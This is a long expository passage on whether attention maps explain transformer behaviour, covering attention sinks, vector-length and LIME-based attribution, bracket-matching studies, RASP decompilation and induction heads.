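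Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on three language models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, using 400 examples from each dataset. One test removed the five highest-scoring sources and measured how much less likely the original statement became. The other checked whether the scores correctly ranked the effects of random deletions. AT2 consistently did better than gradients and a plain average of the attention weights. It did about as well as the slower deletion methods, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did quite poorly.

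In one example, Phi-3.5-mini took a football report as input and generated the statement that a kicker's shortest field goal was 21 yards. AT2 gave high scores to tokens related to that statement, while averaged attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

These tests favour AT2 to some extent, because they judge it by the kind of deletion it learned to predict. A more independent test used HotpotQA, a dataset that pairs each question with several passages, most of them irrelevant. Keeping only the passages that AT2 scored highest improved the models' answers more than selecting passages by averaged attention did. This shows that the learned coefficients extract something useful that the plain average misses, though it doesn't prove that the scores are faithful.

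AT2 still credits attention to each position to the token originally there, even in late layers. It may succeed despite the mixing because training can reduce the influence of heads for which this assumption fails. Scoring whole sentences should also help if mixing in these models is mostly local, as it is in BERT, because a hidden state would then absorb much of its information from its own sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not test either explanation. AT2's scores estimate how much a statement would change if a source were hidden, but they do not show which positions and layers carried the source's information.

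## Attention to tokens that contribute little

Trained transformers often give most of their attention to tokens with little content. Much of BERT's attention goes to the separator, the marker at the end of each text segment, and much of a decoder model's goes to the first token, whatever it is. An attention map that highlights these tokens seems a poor explanation of why a model labeled a review negative. Do these tokens contribute to the output in proportion to their attention weights, and if not, why do models attend to them?

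### The separator in BERT

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran the smaller BERT model on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, most of them 128 tokens long. Each passage contained two separator tokens, which would receive about 1.6% of the attention if BERT spread it evenly. In layers 6 to 10, the separators received more than half of the attention.

Clark and colleagues suggest that a head attends to the separator when its function does not apply, which they call a "no-op" (no operation). For example, one head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs and picks the right verb 87% of the time. Words other than nouns have no such verb, and in this head they mostly attend to the separator. Another possible explanation is that the separator collects information about its whole segment for other heads to read. Heads should then attend broadly over the segment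 when they process the separator, but Clark and colleagues found that they put more than 90% of that attention on the two separators.

To test the idea, Clark and colleagues computed the gradient of BERT's training loss with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 on, the gradients for the separator were very small. They conclude that attending more or less to the separator does not substantially change BERT's outputs. This conclusion is too strong, because attending less to the separator means attending more to other tokens, whose contributions may be much larger. The small gradients better support the narrower claim that the separator's own value vector has little effect.

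### Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the separator's contribution directly. They write a head's output at position *i* as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

The transformed vector of token *j*, *f*(*x<sub>j</sub>*), is its value vector converted to the size of a hidden state, as in Brunner and colleagues' proof. Kobayashi and colleagues measure each token's contribution by the length of this vector after multiplying it by the attention weight *α*, written ‖*αf*(*x*)‖.

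This invented example shows how a weight of 0.8 can contribute less than a weight of 0.1.

| Token | Attention weight | Transformed vector | Length | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| separator | 0.8 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| dull | 0.1 | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.50 |
| film | 0.1 | (1.5, −2) | 2.5 | 0.25 |

The head's output is (0.69, 0.52). Lowering only the separator's weight by 0.1 gives (0.66, 0.48), a small difference, as the gradient test would suggest. But moving that 0.1 to "dull" gives (0.96, 0.88).

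In this example the longest vector is ten times the length of the shortest. Real vectors can differ by as much. In the BERT head with the most variation, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. But the standard deviation of the lengths within a head averaged only 22% of the mean, so for many tokens the contributions should be roughly proportional to the weights.

Kobayashi and colleagues analysed 992 of Clark and colleagues' passages and found that the more attention the separator got, the shorter its transformed vector tended to be (rank correlation −0.69). For ordinary tokens, the correlation was close to zero (−0.06). The separator's contribution was also generally small. These findings support the no-op interpretation more directly than effective attention does, since effective attention can be zero for a token that has a large effect.

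BERT also seems to limit the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors rather than lower attention weights. Words that were rarer in the training data tended to have longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75). Rarity had almost no correlation with attention weight (0.06), so an attention map would not show this effect.

The measure uses only the length of each vector and ignores its direction. If the vector for "film" were (−3, −4), it would exactly cancel the contribution of "dull", yet both would score 0.50. The measure also covers only the output of attention in one layer, so it doesn't show what later layers do with that output.

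### A test on word alignment

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested their measure on translation, where people can mark which German word corresponds to which English one. They trained a German-English transformer and, for each English word, picked the German word with either the highest attention weight or the greatest weighted length. The alignment error rate measures how much these choices differ from the human alignments.

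The result depends on which English word we consider. To produce "student", the model reads the previous word, "a". At that step, the early layers attend to the German word for "a", while the later layers attend to the German word for "student". The table gives the error rate in the best layer, averaged over five training runs.

| English word to align | Highest attention weight | Greatest weighted length |
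|---|---|---|
| The word the model is about to produce | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| The word the model has just read | 29.8 | 25.0 |

Weighted lengths gave better alignments in both cases, partly because the end-of-sentence marker gets heavy attention but has a short vector. The best result falls between those of two dedicated alignment programs, which scored 28.4 and 21.0. However, choosing the right English word reduced the error much more than adding the vector lengths did. Agreement with human alignments shows that the links are linguistically plausible, but it does not show that the translation depended on them.

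### The sign of a contribution

Attention weights and vector lengths are never negative, so neither can show that a word counts against the label a model chooses. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out exactly what attention leaves out in a model simple enough for a full mathematical analysis. The model classifies film reviews using one layer of attention and a linear output layer, without residual connections or feed-forward layers. With a single head, its output is a weighted sum of word scores, as in Jain and Wallace's classifiers:

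$$f = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(w \cdot v_t)$$

Here *w* holds the weights of the output layer, and a positive total means a positive review. A word's score, *w* · *v<sub>t</sub>*, can be negative or zero.

Lopardo and colleagues then derived what two other methods would report about this model. The gradient with respect to a word's input vector *e<sub>t</sub>* is

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t\left[\,W_v^{T} w + \frac{w\cdot(v_t - \tilde v)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\; W_k^{T} q\,\right]$$

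*W<sub>v</sub>* and *W<sub>k</sub>* are the value and key matrices, *q* is the query of the classification marker, and *ṽ* is the head's output. The first term in the brackets comes from the change in the word's value vector, and the second from the change in its key, which shifts attention towards or away from the word. As in Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder, the attention weight is a factor of the gradient, so some correlation between the weight and the gradient is built in. But the bracketed expression also depends on the output layer, which attention weights don't take into account.

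The other method is LIME, which here alters a text by replacing random sets of words with a placeholder. For long texts in which no word repeats, Lopardo and colleagues prove that the score LIME gives to a word is approximately

$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\; w\cdot\left(\alpha_t v_t - \alpha_{h,t} v_{h,t}\right)$$

where *h* marks the attention weight and value vector that the placeholder would have in the same position. LIME therefore compares the word's contribution with the placeholder's. The next table applies the formula to three words from a long review, using invented numbers and a placeholder contribution of 0.02.

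| Word | Attention weight | Score | Contribution | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | −0.03 |
| dull | 0.10 | −4 | −0.40 | −0.63 |
| superb | 0.05 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

An attention map would highlight "film", which contributes nothing, and would show "dull" and "superb" in the same colour although they have opposite effects. Lopardo and colleagues found a similar problem in a real sentence. Attention ranked "popular" highest, unlike all the other methods, and only LIME and gradient times input showed that some words had a negative effect.

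They conclude that gradients and LIME can be more informative than attention weights alone. The formulas for this model support that conclusion, since both methods account for the value vectors and the output layer. They did not prove the same for deeper models, but they trained a six-layer classifier and compared LIME with first-layer attention. For one negative review, the correlation was −0.42, or 0.67 when they took the absolute values of the LIME scores. This is consistent with attention missing the sign of a token's contribution, but it is only one review. The LIME theorem also assumes that the exponentials in the softmax stay within fixed limits as texts get longer. No token can then keep half of the attention in a long text, so the theorem does not cover heads that concentrate attention this way, as heads in many decoder models do.

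### The first token in decoder models

Researchers came across the decoder version of this problem while trying to save memory. A chatbot stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and it can use less memory by keeping only the most recent ones. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that this fails as soon as the first few tokens are dropped. They measured the perplexity of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a book of 65,000 tokens. Lower perplexity means that a model predicts a text better.

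| Tokens kept in storage | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The last 1,024 | 5,158 |
| The first 4 and the last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and the last 1,020 | 5.60 |

Replacing the first tokens with line breaks worked almost as well as keeping the originals, so the model needed tokens in those positions, but their content mattered little. Xiao and colleagues call such tokens attention sinks. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, heads in all but the first two layers attended heavily to the first token. Falcon-7B depended less on its first tokens, and dropping them raised its perplexity only from 12.1 to 17.9.

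Xiao and colleagues trace the pattern to the softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to one. Even when no token is relevant, the weight has to go somewhere, and the first token is a convenient place because every later position can attend to it. Removing that token shifts its weight to the remaining tokens. In the example with the separator, removing the token with a weight of 0.8 would raise the weights of "dull" and "film" from 0.1 to 0.5 each and make the head's output almost three times as long, even though the head should have added little.

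Attention concentrates on the first token enough to distort averages. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token receives 52% of all attention, according to *From Attention to Activation* (2024). Dangal and Shakya encountered this distortion when they measured how attention falls with distance. In the smaller LLaMA, attention to tokens 100 positions back appeared to be 3.7 times as high as attention to tokens 5 positions back. They attribute this to the first token, which was 100 positions back in some of their samples, and excluded the measurement.

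A decoder can distinguish its first token from the rest because that token can attend only to itself. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the first attention layer already separates it from all later tokens, and that a few neurons then make its hidden state unusually large. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that its keys and values are small. The token still gets high attention scores because its keys point in nearly the same direction as the queries. It therefore has a large attention weight but a small value vector, much as the separator token does in BERT.

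### What sinks do

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that sinks keep a model from mixing its tokens too much. Every attention layer averages information across positions, so after many layers the hidden states could become too similar to be useful. A head that attends to the first token adds almost nothing, so the residual connection passes each hidden state on nearly unchanged.

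One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B is a clear example. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker the shortest. Barbero and colleagues also changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and found that the effect spread much further through the model when they had removed the marker.

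Their theory predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. They counted the heads in the Llama 3.1 models that gave the first token at least 80% of their attention on average. The share was 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% in the one with 70 billion and 78% in the one with 405 billion. In small models they trained themselves, sinks were almost absent after training on texts of 128 tokens and common after training on longer ones. These results fit the theory but don't rule out another explanation. If heads use sinks to hold unused attention, sinks should also be more common after training on longer texts, which contain more tokens irrelevant to a given head.

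Other researchers describe the sink as a gate that controls how strongly a head acts. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) argues that the sink's weight plays this role, and the formula for a head's output shows why. If the first token has weight *s* and a value vector close to zero, then

$$o_i \approx (1-s)\sum_{j>1} \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1-s}\, v_j$$

The sum is what the head would output if it ignored the first token, and 1 − *s* scales it. With *s* = 0.9, the head's output is a tenth of its full strength. This is compatible with Barbero and colleagues' account, because reducing the output of heads also reduces mixing.

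A token can contribute almost nothing to a head's output and still matter to how the model works. A large weight on the first token is not evidence that the model used that token's content, so reading the attention map as a ranking of words is misleading. But the weight does indicate how active the head was. Hiding the first token and rescaling the other weights to make the map more readable would remove this information, and a nearly inactive head would look like a strong link between two words.

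Removing the sink can also make a model's predictions much worse. Barbero and colleagues trained a model of about 120 million parameters with a marker always in first position. When they left the marker out at test time, the share of heads with a sink fell from 91% to almost zero, and the model's loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. This shows that the model depended on the marker, but it doesn't show why, since every training text had one. Models trained without a fixed marker formed sinks at whatever token came first.

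### Models with weaker sinks

If heads use sinks because their weights must sum to one, relaxing that requirement should reduce their use of sinks. One proposal adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax, so the weights can sum to less than one. Xiao and colleagues tried this in a model with 160 million parameters, but the model still relied partly on its first tokens. A trained marker at the start of every text worked better for their purpose, since the model then needed only that one token. The marker gives the sink a fixed place but does not remove it.

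Gated attention has had more success. It multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) gives as

$$g_h(x) = \sigma(x W_h^g)$$

where *x* is the hidden state, *W<sub>h</sub><sup>g</sup>* is a trained matrix for head *h*, and *σ* converts the result to the range from 0 to 1. The attention weights still sum to one, but the head no longer needs a sink to reduce its output. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, cite measurements by Qiu and colleagues on a model with 15 billion parameters. Gating cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%.

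*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) supports the view that sinks act as gates. Adding gates that depended on the current hidden state eliminated sinks entirely, whether the gates controlled whole heads or single entries of a head's output. Adding gates that were constant, or that depended only on a token's position or identity, did not. Sinks therefore seem to serve a function that requires information about the context.

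Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in models with about a million parameters. Gating lowered the sink's share from 32% to 26%, but the ungated model's share ranged from 9% to 46% across three training runs. Their gates also stayed mostly open, with an average value of 0.69 compared with 0.12 in Qiu and colleagues' model, probably because training was short. When they trained the ungated model to predict only the final answer instead of every token, the sink's share fell to 5%. They conclude that the training objective produces the sink, "not the architecture". But Qiu and colleagues' larger model lost most of its sink when its architecture changed, so both seem to matter.

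Sinks still appear in newer models. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) shows a head in the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 that attends strongly to the first token. Other developers, including those of Qwen3-Next and the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, have adopted gates. Rizwan and colleagues note that Kimi K3's technical report gives benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks.

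Weaker sinks make attention maps look more sensible, but the maps are still incomplete. In a gated model, a head can give "dull" a weight of 0.7 while its gate is at 0.02, so the map shows a strong link that adds almost nothing to the hidden state. The map would show a sink, but it doesn't show the gate's value. In Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers replace softmax attention with a running summary of the text, so a conventional attention map could cover only the other 24.

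## Bracket matching: one task, many attention patterns

An attention map for a film review is hard to check because nobody has a step-by-step method for classifying reviews. Bracket matching has such a method, which suggests what the attention should look like. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) proved that transformers can solve the task with very different attention patterns, and found that ordinary training produces this variety. They criticize "myopic" methods, which examine only individual components of a model, such as one attention pattern or weight matrix.

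### The task and the obvious algorithm

A Dyck string is a sequence of brackets in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket, correctly nested. The bounded version also limits the nesting depth. The model reads a string and predicts the next bracket. It can't predict the type of an opening bracket with certainty, but a closing bracket can be of only one type.

An algorithm can solve the task with a stack, a list from which only the most recently added item can be removed. It adds each opening bracket to the stack and removes the top one whenever a bracket closes. The table shows these steps for the start of a string, `( { } { ( )`.

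| Bracket read | Stack afterwards | Closing bracket allowed next |
|---|---|---|
| ( | ( | ) |
| { | ( { | } |
| } | ( | ) |
| { | ( { | } |
| ( | ( { ( | ) |
| ) | ( { | } |

A transformer could imitate this by attending from the last bracket to the top of the stack, here the second `{`. This stack-like pattern would be easy to read because the attention map would highlight exactly the bracket that determines the answer.

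### What a two-layer solution requires

Wen, Li and colleagues' main theorem concerns two-layer transformers. It assumes that after the first layer, a bracket's hidden state records only its type, its depth, and whether it opens or closes. The second layer must then determine which bracket is still open.

The theorem uses the fact that inserting a complete pair such as `{ }` doesn't change which closing bracket may come next. If the pair left any trace in the second layer's weighted sum, enough copies of it would swamp the information about the brackets that are still open. The contributions of the two brackets must therefore cancel. Let *s*(*q*, *o*) and *s*(*q*, *c*) be the scores that a closing bracket *q* gives to an opening bracket *o* and its partner *c*, with value vectors *v<sub>o</sub>* and *v<sub>c</sub>*. Apart from anything the later steps ignore, cancelling means that

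$$e^{s(q,o)}\, v_o + e^{s(q,c)}\, v_c = 0$$

The value vectors do not depend on *q*, so the difference between the two scores can't either:

$$s(q,o) - s(q,c) = s(q',o) - s(q',c)$$

for any two closing brackets *q* and *q*′. Wen, Li and colleagues call this the balance condition. They prove that it is both necessary and sufficient for optimal predictions on strings of any length, given suitable value vectors and a suitable final network. For strings of limited length, an approximate version is enough.

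The condition restricts attention surprisingly little. It fixes the ratio between the weights on two matching brackets, but not how much attention the pair receives or which bracket receives more. Uniform attention satisfies it automatically.

The next table shows three attention patterns for the last bracket in the example. The numbers are invented, but each pattern can produce the correct prediction, `}`.

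| Pattern | ( | { | } | { | ( | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-like | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Mostly on closing brackets | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Suppose attention is uniform and the value vectors have one entry for each combination of bracket type and depth. An opening bracket puts 1 in its entry, and the matching closing bracket puts −1 in the same entry. The weighted sum is then 1/6 for `(` at depth 1, 1/6 for `{` at depth 2, and 0 for `(` at depth 3. The nonzero entries are the contents of the stack, and the final network only has to find the deepest one.

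In the last row, closing brackets get three times as much attention as opening ones, so their value vectors need −1/3 instead of −1. The sum is 0.1, 0.1 and 0, which leads to the same answer. But an attention map would highlight `}` and `)`, which only cancel their partners. Someone who looked only at the map would probably conclude that the model had not learned to match brackets, but could see how it does so by also looking at the value vectors.

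### Hiding a solution in a random network

Another theorem extends the warning from attention patterns to weight matrices. It shows that a large enough transformer with random weights very probably contains a good approximation of any given smaller transformer. Setting some of the individual weights to zero, while leaving the rest at their random values, uncovers this approximation.

A matrix in the pruned network may therefore look like random numbers with gaps, even though the whole network matches brackets correctly. The same random network could also be pruned to do something else, so the values left in one matrix are a poor guide to the task. This proves that such networks exist, but it doesn't show that training produces them. Because they exist, inspecting heads or matrices one at a time isn't guaranteed to reveal what a model does.

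### What training produced

Wen, Li and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer to find out what ordinary training does. The models were at least 97% accurate, but their second-layer attention typically did not exactly match the stack-like pattern. The paper gives no percentage for how often a stack-like pattern appeared.

Wen, Li and colleagues measured how much attention differed between models that solved the task. Attention variation is the sum of the squared differences between two models' attention weights on the same string, so identical patterns score 0. The average was 2.20 for one version of the architecture and 2.27 for another, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. The trained models' attention therefore varied only about a fifth less than would be expected by chance. They also examined larger models and gave examples of attention patterns that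 look interpretable but are misleading.

They then added a penalty that pushes models towards the balance condition by encouraging them to respond in the same way before and after a balanced group of brackets is inserted. This made attention more balanced and improved accuracy on strings longer than those in training. Results were weaker on Dyck prefixes, which are strings that stop before every bracket has closed. The penalty doesn't make attention easier to read, because attention can be perfectly balanced by being uniform, without highlighting any bracket.

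These results go further than Brunner and colleagues' proof that different attention weights in one head can give the same output, because the model may never compute those alternative weights. Here, a separately trained model computes each pattern. Wiegreffe and Pinter had already seen attention vary between training runs of recurrent models, but they used data such as film reviews and medical records, where nobody knows what the attention should be.

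Each map could accurately describe its own model, so the variation doesn't show that any of them is unfaithful. It does show that we can't infer a model's algorithm from its attention map. A model without a stack-like pattern may still be able to match brackets, and knowing the standard algorithm isn't enough to predict what a model's attention will look like.

### Models that do attend to the top of the stack

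Some transformers do learn the expected pattern. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, also trained models with two layers and one head per layer, using 20 to 40 types of bracket and depths of up to 18. At closing brackets, about 98% or more of the second layer's attention went to the top of the stack, compared with less than 2% if attention had been uniform.

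They then blocked attention to that one position. The table gives the accuracy for pairs of brackets at least ten positions apart, calculated from the drops they report.

| Bracket types | Maximum depth | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Guessing the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 100.0% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| 30 | 14 | 99.8% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 40 | 10 | 99.9% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| 40 | 18 | 99.9% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

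The models did no better than guessing, so they had no other way to find the right bracket. Blocking a random position lowered accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, although this is a weak control because a random position usually receives almost no attention. In a further test that supports the result, Sharma and colleagues changed an opening bracket so that the model made a mistake, then copied hidden states from the original run into the altered one. Copying the closing bracket's state from before the second layer's attention never corrected the mistake, but copying it from after that step always did. As they acknowledge, the design guarantees the perfect recovery, but the complete lack of recovery one step earlier is informative.

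In these models, the attention map does highlight the bracket that the prediction depends on. This is compatible with the theory, which allows many patterns and doesn't predict which one training will favour, but it conflicts with the impression that readable attention is unusual for this task. The two studies used different training set-ups, and their measures may explain part of the disagreement, since Sharma and colleagues looked only at attention from closing brackets, while attention variation compares whole grids. Nobody seems to have established which difference matters most.

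Even here, the specialised attention wasn't always in the same layer. In one additional training run, the model reached similar accuracy with it in the first layer instead of the second, so a researcher who inspected only the second layer would have missed it.

The same study shows that testing one component can mislead. Sharma and colleagues could use the hidden states to estimate a bracket's depth and its distance from other brackets, but with moderate accuracy at best. Removing the eight directions that best encoded distance lowered the model's accuracy by 1.5 points, whereas removing eight random directions lowered it by 48.5. This suggests the model doesn't use the information. But removing such directions from the queries and keys reduced attention to the top of the stack by 0.78 or more, and they conclude that the information probably helps to direct attention. They report no comparison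 with random directions for the test on queries and keys, so some of the effect may come from general damage to the model.

### Recovering an algorithm from the whole model

If separate parts are ambiguous, one alternative is to translate the whole model into a readable program. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, developed a method for doing this with small models. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. The method works in three stages:

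1. Rewrite the model as a program that follows every path from the input through the attention and feed-forward layers.
2. Delete the parts that have little effect on the output.
3. Replace the remaining matrices and functions with simple ones, such as "select the previous token", where this preserves the model's behaviour.

For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, the first stage produced a program of more than 16 million lines, which pruning reduced to three. Huang and colleagues count the method as successful if the short program makes the same predictions as the model on at least 90% of inputs.

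They applied it to bracket strings with only one bracket type, where counting replaces the stack. In the model for strings of depth four, attention is uniform. It calculates the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the single marker that starts the string. For an input with two opening brackets and one closing bracket, these shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the current depth is

$$\frac{0.5 - 0.25}{0.25} = 1$$

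The next step applies three rules. Another bracket may open if the depth is below four, a bracket may close if the depth is above zero, and the string may end if the depth is zero. An attention map for this model would show the same weight on every token, yet the program explains the model's predictions for any string of this kind.

The models for depths two and twelve attended unequally to opening and closing brackets, and later steps compensated. Huang and colleagues describe these models' programs as more complicated variants of the same algorithm. So the whole-model method revealed a common solution that the differing attention patterns alone would not have shown.

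The method failed for depth three because that model performed poorly once its normalisation steps were simplified. Overall, the method succeeded on nine of the 14 formal languages where a model generalised to strings longer than those in its training data, and on none of the three where no model did. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that models which don't generalise have no short program to find. If so, some of the unbalanced models in Wen, Li and colleagues' study may have no simple algorithm either, though nobody has tested this.

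Analysing the whole model does not guarantee a single explanation. For copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats, Huang and colleagues extracted two different programs from different models. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports a more serious problem within a single network. Several circuits (subsets of the network) could reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the network in causal tests. A whole-model explanation still has an advantage over an attention map because it makes predictions about the model's output that can be proved wrong.

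### From brackets to natural language

All of this evidence comes from artificial tasks and models far smaller than those in everyday use. Bracket matching is also unusual because a single earlier token determines the answer. Sharma and colleagues point out that tasks that require combining several pieces of information might rely less on such concentrated attention.

They ran a small test closer to language, in which a model had to make a verb agree with its subject despite other nouns in between. In three of four training runs, the model relied on a single link from the verb to the subject in the second layer, and blocking it reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, some of the information travelled through the first layer, so accuracy collapsed only when the links in both layers were blocked. The task is still artificial, because the sentences followed a fixed template and the models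 were trained on nothing else.

Bracket matching occurs in models trained on ordinary data. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, found heads that help to match brackets in a two-layer model with no feed-forward layers, trained on a broad collection of text and code. These heads learn common sequences of tokens, with or without gaps, and some of the sequences involve matching brackets. Wang and colleagues chose their examples from the tokens where removing a head did the most damage, so the examples don't show what the heads do most of the time.

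In language models more generally, the kinds of attention that develop seem to vary less between training runs than their locations do. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compared different random seeds of Pythia, a family of small to medium-sized language models. Heads that attend to the previous token tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, but in different layers and positions. A claim about a particular head therefore may not hold in a retrained copy of the model, even if another head there has the same pattern.

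*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) measured such differences on a larger scale, with up to 50 training runs for each of 26 GPT-style designs. It matched each head with the most similar head in the same layer of another run, then averaged the cosine similarity of their attention weights. In an eight-layer model, the average fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. It also fell as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens.

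A similarity of 0.70 is weaker evidence of agreement between heads than it seems. Each head is compared with its best match, and in a decoder the first position always attends entirely to itself, so any two heads agree there. Heads that both attend mostly to the first token would also score highly, even if they did different work. However, Bali and colleagues found that weight decay, a common training technique that keeps weights small, made heads considerably more consistent. The hidden states were also much more stable between runs than the attention heads, so models with different attention maps may still represent a text in similar ways.

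## Explaining behaviour from the trained weights

The trained matrices of a model that matches brackets can show what its attention is for, while its attention maps reveal little about how it does the matching. The strongest case that people can explain transformers from their internal workings comes from studying the matrices of language models in the same way. Researchers work out what a model's matrices do, use this to predict its behaviour, and change the model to test the prediction. Elhage and colleagues set out the mathematics in 2021, using models small enough to understand from their weights.

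### Where a head attends and what it copies

Let *W<sub>Q</sub>*, *W<sub>K</sub>* and *W<sub>V</sub>* be a head's query, key and value matrices, and *W<sub>O</sub>* its part of the matrix that joins the heads. Elhage and colleagues rewrite the head so that these matrices appear only in two products. If *x<sub>i</sub>* is the hidden state at position *i*, then

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{T}\,(W_Q^{T}W_K)\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\,x_j$$

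The query-key part, *W<sub>Q</sub><sup>T</sup>W<sub>K</sub>*, gives the scores *s<sub>ij</sub>* used to compute the attention weights *α<sub>ij</sub>*. The output-value part, *W<sub>O</sub>W<sub>V</sub>*, determines what each attended position adds to the output. An attention map covers only the query-key part, so two heads can have identical maps even if one makes the word it attends to more likely to come next and the other makes it less likely.

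### Reading a one-layer model

Elhage and colleagues simplified the transformer by removing the feed-forward layers and ignoring normalisation. With a single layer of attention, the scores the model gives to every possible next token are then

$$\text{scores}_i = W_U\,e_i + \sum_h \sum_j \alpha^h_{ij}\; W_U W_O^h W_V^h\, e_j$$

Here *e<sub>j</sub>* is the input vector of token *j*, *h* runs over the heads, and *W<sub>U</sub>* is the final matrix, which converts a hidden state into scores for the next token. The first term depends only on the current token, so it can capture only which tokens tend to follow that token, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each head adds the effect of earlier tokens.

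Multiplying out the matrices gives two tables for each head, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. One table gives the attention score between any current token and any earlier token. The other shows how much each attended token raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. In "keep … in mind", for example, a head at "in" attends back to "keep" and raises the score of "mind".

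The tables can also be used to predict mistakes. A head's effect on the next token depends on the token it attends to, and the current token affects only how strongly the head attends to it. In an invented example, a head has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Attending fully to "keep" would add 4 to the score of "mind" and 3 to the score of "bay", whether the current token is "in" or "at", so the head would also raise the scores of the mistakes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

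| Current token | Attention to "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| at | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

After "keep", the head can't make "in mind" and "at bay" more likely without also making "in bay" and "at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their models' tables. An attention map would not reveal them, since attending to "keep" is correct for both "in mind" and "at bay".

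This is an explanation from the trained weights, but it is hard to use because, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to understanding a large database, where they know the algorithm but nobody can hold the contents in their head. Summaries help somewhat. For example, 10 of the 12 heads in one model mostly copied, meaning that attending to a token made the same token more likely to come next.

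### Induction heads

With two layers, heads in the second layer can use the results of heads in the first. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text by predicting B after "A B … A". If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the head predicts "Sally".

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at "Sally" attends to "Aunt". It adds information to the hidden state at "Sally" that the token before it was "Aunt".
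2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its keys from these updated hidden states. At the second "Aunt", its query matches the key at "Sally", because that key now carries the information about "Aunt".
3. The induction head attends to "Sally", and its output-value part raises the probability that "Sally" comes next.

If the current token hasn't appeared before, the head uses the first token as an attention sink.

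Elhage and colleagues tested this account on random tokens repeated three times, where the model can't rely on which words usually occur together. The heads still attended to the token that had followed the previous occurrence of the current token. The query-key matrices also matched identical tokens, and the output-value matrices copied them, as the mechanism requires. A programming error affected one of the paper's diagrams. The corrected diagram confirmed the role of the previous-token head but showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

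Olsson and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then asked how much these heads contribute to in-context learning, a model's ability to improve its predictions using earlier parts of the same text. They found that induction heads form during a short period early in training, when in-context learning also improves sharply. Their evidence was causal for small attention-only models but mostly correlational for larger models with feed-forward layers. According to a later note on the page by Elhage and colleagues, several researchers had reproduced the general results by early 2023.

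An induction head's attention map correctly identifies the word the head copied, with a line from the second "Aunt" to "Sally". But the map doesn't show why the head attended to "Sally" and not to another name, which depends on how the first "Aunt" affected the head's keys. The previous-token head's map has a line from "Sally" back to the first "Aunt", but it doesn't show how a later head will use that information.

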